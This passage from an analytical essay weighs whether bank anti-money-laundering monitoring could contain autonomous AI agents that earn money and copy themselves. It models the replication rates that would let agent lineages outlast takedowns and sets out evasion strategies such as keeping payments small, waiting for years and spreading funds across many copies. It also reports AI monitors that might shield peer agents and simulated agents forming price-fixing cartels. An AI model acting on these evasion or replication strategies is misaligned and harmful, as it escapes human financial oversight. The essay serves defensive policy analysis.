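The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a later test with the Bank of England, had a less dramatic result. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, and the models flagged the riskiest 1%. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which could see payments between all the banks but knew little about the customers, found 39%. Banks that used the operator's risk scores found 49%.

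The two projects' results are more consistent than they look. Aurora's jump from 25% to 80% reflects both better software and a wider view, whereas Hertha used the same type of model throughout, so its rise from 44% to 49% reflects only the extra data. Aurora also used complex cross-border schemes, where a wider view should help most, while Hertha covered one country and included schemes with no network pattern. For some schemes with many accounts at different banks, which most resemble a group of copies, the wider view doubled accuracy.

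Neither project tested AI agents, and agents may be harder to find than these launderers. The models worked by learning from known cases. In Hertha, a payment system looking for unusual behaviour without any examples found only 6% of the illicit accounts. When banks used models to look for types of scheme that were not in the training data, they found 33% alone and 41% with the operator's help. A group of agents that earned and spent their own money would be a new type of scheme, and they would not need to pass the money through layers of accounts. Hertha also left out business accounts, cross-border payment systems and cryptocurrency networks, which such agents would probably use.

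Banks cannot simply start using these systems, because sharing customers' data raises legal and privacy problems that the simulations could avoid. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page, last updated in July 2025, a second phase was supposed to include real-world trials.

### Too few investigators

Detecting more suspicious activity creates more work for people. One global bank in the HKMA's case studies filed more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or about 375 a day. Supervisors are stretched too. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the UK's FCA is preparing to supervise the AML controls of about 60,000 more businesses, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it regulates. If a thousand agents can each trigger an investigation, they might overwhelm the investigators even without trying to avoid detection.

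AI can relieve some of this pressure. The same global bank, which monitors more than a billion transactions a month, replaced fixed rules with an AI system. It reports that the system raises 60% fewer false alarms and detects two to four times as much suspicious activity, and that investigations take about half as long.

Suppose 1,000 alerts take an hour each to review and 950 of them are false, a rate of 95%, which Hertha cites as the high end for existing systems. After the bank's improvements, there would be 380 false alerts and 100 to 200 real ones, and reviewing them all would take 240 to 290 hours instead of 1,000. If the number of alerts doubled every year, that saving would be gone in about two years. The real alerts would also become reports for the authorities to read, so part of the bottleneck would move from the bank to the police.

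The FCA is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" too, but for market abuse rather than money laundering.

Software could go further and freeze accounts without waiting for a human. That would be enough for containment, but it would also freeze some innocent customers' accounts. In Hertha, only 5% of the 500 accounts that the payment system rated riskiest were innocent, so freezing them automatically might be acceptable if the owners could appeal quickly. But when the system flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent. Few banks could freeze all the flagged accounts without a person checking them first.

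AI monitors may also share weaknesses with the agents they watch. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on self-sovereign agents, warning that oversight breaks down if a monitor protects its peer. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. Vaid's AI reviewer, which approved only one cheat, shows that such a monitor can be very accurate on a narrow task. A bank's task is broader, and much of the relevant information is at other banks.

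### Replication against takedown

If a few agents get through, the danger depends on whether each is one small account or the start of many. Qu and colleagues call a group of coordinated copies a lineage. It can persist even if no individual copy does, as long as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

where λ(spawn) is the rate at which new working copies come online and λ(takedown) is the rate at which anybody stops them.

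Money limits the spawn rate, because a copy can start another only after it has covered its own costs and saved enough to set up the new one. In a hypothetical example, each copy saves $5 a month, and setting up a new one costs $40 plus the cost of opening an account. Each application costs $1, and hosts, platforms and banks together stop 5% of copies a month.

| | 90% refusal rate | 99% refusal rate |
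|---|---|---|
| Average cost of opening an account | $10 | $100 |
| Total cost of a new copy | $50 | $140 |
| Time to save for it | 10 months | 28 months |
| New copies per existing copy per month | 10% | 3.6% |
| Copies stopped per month | 5% | 5% |
| Result | grows 5% a month | shrinks 1.4% a month |

By the repeated-attempts formula, a 99% refusal rate does almost nothing to stop someone who tries 500 times. Here, the same rate determines whether a lineage doubles in 14 months or dies out. Controls can contain agents without keeping every one out, provided that getting in costs enough.

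The effect of a few successes depends on the refusal rate. At the 99% refusal rate, an agent that gets in starts about 0.7 copies on average before somebody stops it, and its entire lineage averages 3.5 agents, including the first. Five successes would lead to about 18 agents in total before the lineages died out. At the 90% refusal rate, a lineage that begins with one agent has a 50% chance of dying out through bad luck, if copies start and stop independently. Starting with five agents reduces that chance to 3%, and a lineage that survives keeps growing.

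Links between copies make persistence harder than the condition suggests, because the condition compares average rates and ignores takedowns that hit every copy at once. If there were a 10% chance each month that a model developer or stablecoin issuer stopped every copy, the lineage would have only an 8% chance of lasting two years, however fast it copied itself. Copying also creates new links, since an agent has to send money to each copy or pay for its server. On a public blockchain, investigators could use those payments to trace which agent created which copy.

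Growth would also reduce the $5 surplus, because copies that offer the same service compete for the same customers. Each new translator slightly lowers what the others earn. At present there is usually no surplus. All 15 businesses in the Andon Labs test lost money, and copying them would have multiplied the losses.

Qu and colleagues argue that even rare self-sovereign agents could matter, and compare them to early malware and botnets. The comparison is a fair warning about how quickly a few programs can become many, but it fits agents that steal computing power better than agents that rent servers. A botnet spreads by breaking into computers that other people pay for, while an agent that rents its servers needs more income for every copy.

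A criminal can get around the condition by paying for the copies himself. He could run 1,000 agents without any of them earning money or starting another, but the group stops growing when he runs out of money and may stop operating when the police arrest him. An ownerless agent with a windfall could also pay for copies, and there would be nobody to arrest. However, more copies would use up the money sooner. A million dollars that could keep one agent running for about 20 years would last a thousand agents only about a week.

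## Patience and small sums

An agent that cannot afford a thousand copies could instead keep one small account and wait. This suggests another way in which it might escape controls that catch people:

1. Transaction monitoring mostly picks out payments that are large, sudden or unusual for the customer.
2. Human offenders tend to be impatient, so sooner or later they make such payments.
3. An agent could wait for years and keep every payment small and ordinary.
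4. So monitoring that catches human offenders would miss the agent.

### How impatient are offenders?

Crime usually brings immediate rewards, while the punishment comes later, if at all. We would therefore expect people with a high discount rate, who value future rewards much less than immediate ones, to commit more crime.

*Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a survey that nearly all 13-year-olds at school in the Stockholm area filled out in 1966. The children said whether they would rather have 900 kronor now (about $140 in 2013 prices) or 9,000 kronor in five years, and how sure they were. Thirteen percent preferred the smaller sum, which implies a discount rate of at least 58% a year. The researchers then followed the children's criminal records up to age 31.

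About 29% of the 6,749 boys in the analysis had a conviction by then. After adjusting for intelligence and for the parents' education and income, the rate was 9.3 percentage points lower for boys certain they would wait than for those certain they would take the money at once. This association was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime.

But the difference in crime came from the small group of boys who were sure they would take the money at once. Those who would only "probably" take it had about the same risk as the most patient boys. Impatience also predicted whether a boy ever offended better than it predicted how often he did. The choice was hypothetical, so the children had nothing to lose by answering carelessly.

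*Preferences predict who commits crime among young men* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2022) compared the criminal records of 2,254 young Danish men with their choices between earlier and later payments of real money. With other differences held constant, the most impatient were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conviction than the most patient; the average rate was 13.4%. Willingness to take risks was associated with a larger difference, of about 8 points. Both traits predicted property crime but not drug offences, which limits the support these results give to an argument about money laundering, since so much of the evidence on laundering concerns drug money.

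*Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people with criminal records and found a link between discounting and crime in general. Only two of the studies followed people over time, and their results differed. In one, British men who preferred smaller, earlier sums had more convictions. The other found no link between discounting and violent or property crime among Dutch men on parole who had drug problems.

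So offenders seem somewhat less patient than other people. But most of these offenders are not launderers, which is a larger problem for the argument. Levi and Reuter note that many criminals spend their income immediately, while the "more disciplined" and those with vast profits save. Since launderers are mostly savers, the leakage estimates already describe the more patient offenders. An agent's advantage over them is probably smaller than over a typical thief.

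### Frauds that last for years

Human fraudsters may spend months or even years building up an invented customer's credit record before they borrow as much as they can and disappear, according to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019). One ring did this for ten years with more than 7,000 identities and stole over $200 million, or about $29,000 per identity, before investigators uncovered it.

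One consultancy estimated that synthetic identity fraud cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites an anti-fraud company's figure of more than $35 billion for 2023, though the two firms may have counted different things. Human fraudsters can also have software do the waiting. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns that AI helps fake identities go undetected for longer, and cites a report that this type of fraud grew eightfold worldwide between 2024 and 2025.

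However, the ring's members waited so that they could steal more at the end. An agent that only covered its running costs would leave no unpaid debt for a bank to notice, but it would have far less money.

Cases of employees stealing from their employers provide better evidence of how long a patient offender goes undetected. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from around the world. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition. According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, by the accounting firm Porte Brown, a third lasted less than six months and only 5% lasted more than five years.

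All three figures fit a roughly constant risk of detection of 5% to 6.5% a month. The true risk must be lower, because the data leave out frauds that nobody has discovered. An agent's risk could be lower still. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, whereas an agent working alone has no colleagues. (Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips, and an agent has both.)

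Employees whose frauds lasted longer generally stole more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. But patience may not explain the whole difference, because senior managers steal more than other staff and may also be harder to catch.

### Why small flows are hard to find

Controls often exclude small sums by design. The $10,000 threshold for American cash reports, for example, spares the authorities a report on every cash deposit. Transaction monitoring involves a similar trade-off, because a bank flags more honest customers when it treats smaller or more ordinary payments as suspicious.

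Banks already flag a great many transactions. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, reports that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false alarms and that only 2% to 10% lead to a report to the authorities. Fewer than 10% of those reports are of immediate use to the police. Together, these rates imply that fewer than one alert in 100 is of immediate use. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, puts the average false-alarm rate at 90% to 95%, the top of Redhead's range.

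Redhead thinks banks probably get these results because they look for criminal patterns in a single institution's data. Spotting a change in a known customer's behavior is easier, but that method would not help much against an agent whose payments hardly change from month to month.

Even a very accurate monitoring system produces mostly false alerts when offenders are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 100 are ownerless agents with small accounts. Its system flags 90% of the agents and 1% of everyone else. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 concerns an agent.

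If each alert takes an hour to review, the bank spends 112 hours for every agent it finds. That would be worthwhile to catch a launderer with $1 million, but hard to justify for an agent with $200. For even half its alerts to be correct, the system could flag only about one honest customer in 11,000. A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for accounts whose payments look ordinary.

Filing more reports of suspicious activity would not solve this. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, does not believe that the growing number of these reports is producing proportionate results. Banks might do better by looking at what the money buys, since few people spend nearly all their income on servers and language models. But some small software companies do, so this check would also produce false alarms.

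### Does waiting pay?

Small, steady flows of money are hard to detect. But an agent whose goal is to become rich has to increase those flows, and doing so slowly gives the bank more time to find the agent.

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and wants $1 million. The table shows how long this takes at three growth rates, and the agent's chance of going undetected for that long if the monthly risk of detection is 1% or 5.6%. The 1% figure is an assumption, while the 5.6% figure is derived from workplace frauds, half of which are detected within a year.

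| Monthly growth | Months to reach $1 million | Chance of lasting, 1% monthly risk | Chance of lasting, 5.6% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 234 | 10% | about 1 in 740,000 |
| 10% | 73 | 48% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 38 | 68% | 11% |

At equal monthly risk, the fast agent does much better. Going slowly is meant to reduce that risk, but the slow agent needs about six times as long, so it has to cut its monthly risk to about a sixth, or 0.16%, just to match the fast agent's 68% chance.

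An agent that grows its money slowly might avoid banks' attention while its account is small, but its balance will still grow. Going from $100,000 to $1 million takes 13 months at 20% growth a month and 78 months at 3%, so the slow agent spends six and a half years with a balance that banks look at.

Growth of 3% a month is also high. It equals 43% a year, which hardly any human investor has kept up for two decades. At a more ordinary 0.5% a month, the agent would need 115 years.

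These growth rates are net of running costs, which continue while the agent waits. If its server costs $10 a day, the patient agent would have to earn about $330 in its first month to gain $30, while the hasty one would have to earn about $500 to gain $200. At the start, the patient agent therefore needs to earn two-thirds as much as the hasty one for less than a sixth of the gain. Over 234 months, the server alone would cost about $70,000.

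An agent that waits also becomes outdated. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, and an agent still using ChatGPT's original model would struggle to sell anything today. The agent could switch to a newer model, but a different model might not continue with the plan. The bank's software also improves over time, and because banks keep records for years, a better system can find a pattern in old payments that an earlier one missed.

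### Cautious and reckless agents

If many agents compete, caution may not last. Suppose 10,000 agents start with $1,000 each. 9,900 are cautious, so their money grows by 3% a month and they are never caught. The other 100 are reckless, so their money grows by 20% a month, but each month they have a 5% risk of losing everything.

After 46 months, only about nine of the reckless agents would be left. But they would have more than $4 million each, or about $41 million in total, while all the cautious agents together would have $39 million. If agents spend some of their money on making copies, the reckless ones would also make more copies, and a growing share of all agents would be reckless.

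This is partly good news for the authorities, because much of the money would then be in large, fast-growing accounts, which monitoring detects best. But the cautious agents would remain. An investigator who studied only the agents banks had caught would conclude that agents in general are reckless, even though 99% of them had started out cautious.

The example exaggerates the advantage of speed, because few businesses can grow by 20% a month for nearly four years. It also assumes a bank that catches one reckless agent learns nothing about the others. If the bank could recognise the others by their links or shared habits, cautious agents would do better.

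### Are today's agents patient?

To wait successfully, an agent must prefer later gains to earlier ones and be able to stick to a plan. Researchers have mostly tested the ability to stick to a plan, by putting agents in charge of businesses.

AI agents did poorly in early attempts at running small businesses. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of agents that run online shops, reports that the original Vending-Bench (2025) exposed failures of long-term coherence when an agent operated a simulated vending machine over about 2,000 messages. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office in mid-2025. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first because of an ill-judged discount scheme and other errors. Futurism describes an AI-run kiosk at a newspaper that started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles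 of wine and a live fish.

Newer models do much better, at least in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark's second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year in a competitive version with the highest average balance, $11,182. Researchers have since built more demanding simulations. *MerchantBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay coherent over 365 simulated days of online selling, and *AutoVend* (2026) examines how agents' performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

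However, a simulated year is much easier for an agent to complete than a real one. The agent does not have to wait for it to pass, no developer retires its model halfway through, and no bank reviews its account. In real businesses, agents have mostly lost money within days or weeks.

Agents' preferences are harder to determine. One indirect sign of patience is whether they keep price agreements, since a seller who undercuts the others gains today but may start a price war. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors in the vending simulation and soon sold below it. By contrast, Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. Some models may be more patient than others, but even a patient model might undercut its competitors when a simulation is about to end, or refuse to fix prices because it is illegal.

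Epper and colleagues' method would measure an agent's patience more clearly than simulated businesses do, because an agent that runs out of money in a simulation may have been impatient or just incompetent. Researchers could give an agent its own budget, repeatedly offer it a smaller payment soon or a larger one later, and see whether its choices change when it has bills to pay.

An agent's patience may depend more on its instructions than on any preference of its own. The agents in the three-day business tests had no reason to plan years ahead. A criminal's agent has to work to its owner's schedule, so its ability to wait is of no use if he wants his money within days. Agents without owners have the most freedom to wait, but they have to cover their own running costs in the meantime.

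### When small sums matter

If monitoring never found accounts that handle less than $1,000 a month, this would hardly help the drug wholesaler, because he would need 25 years to move his $300,000 through one such account.

For an ownerless agent, the effect of this ceiling depends on its running costs. The agents in the invoice experiment each spent about $4,000 a month on inference, so an agent like them could not stay under $1,000 and keep running. The ceiling would contain it even if the bank never looked at its account. The agent in Poland needed only about $300 a month for its server and could have stayed below the ceiling indefinitely if it had found customers. As models become cheaper to run, more agents will be able to operate under any given ceiling.

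An agent that survives under the ceiling is not fully contained, but it cannot buy much, which should be good enough in most cases. The exceptions are harms that cost little. The Madrid and London bombings together cost not much more than $10,000, which an agent could accumulate in a few years by saving $300 a month.

Small holdings become more dangerous when many agents combine them. A thousand agents with $1,000 each have $1 million between them on the first day, without having to wait 38 or 234 months. If they send the money to one account to make a large purchase, they link their accounts to one another and create a flow that monitoring can find. But they may not need to pool the money, because each agent could rent one small server and all of them could work on the same task. No bank would then see a large payment, so the cloud and model companies that sell to many of the agents would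 have a better chance of noticing than banks would.
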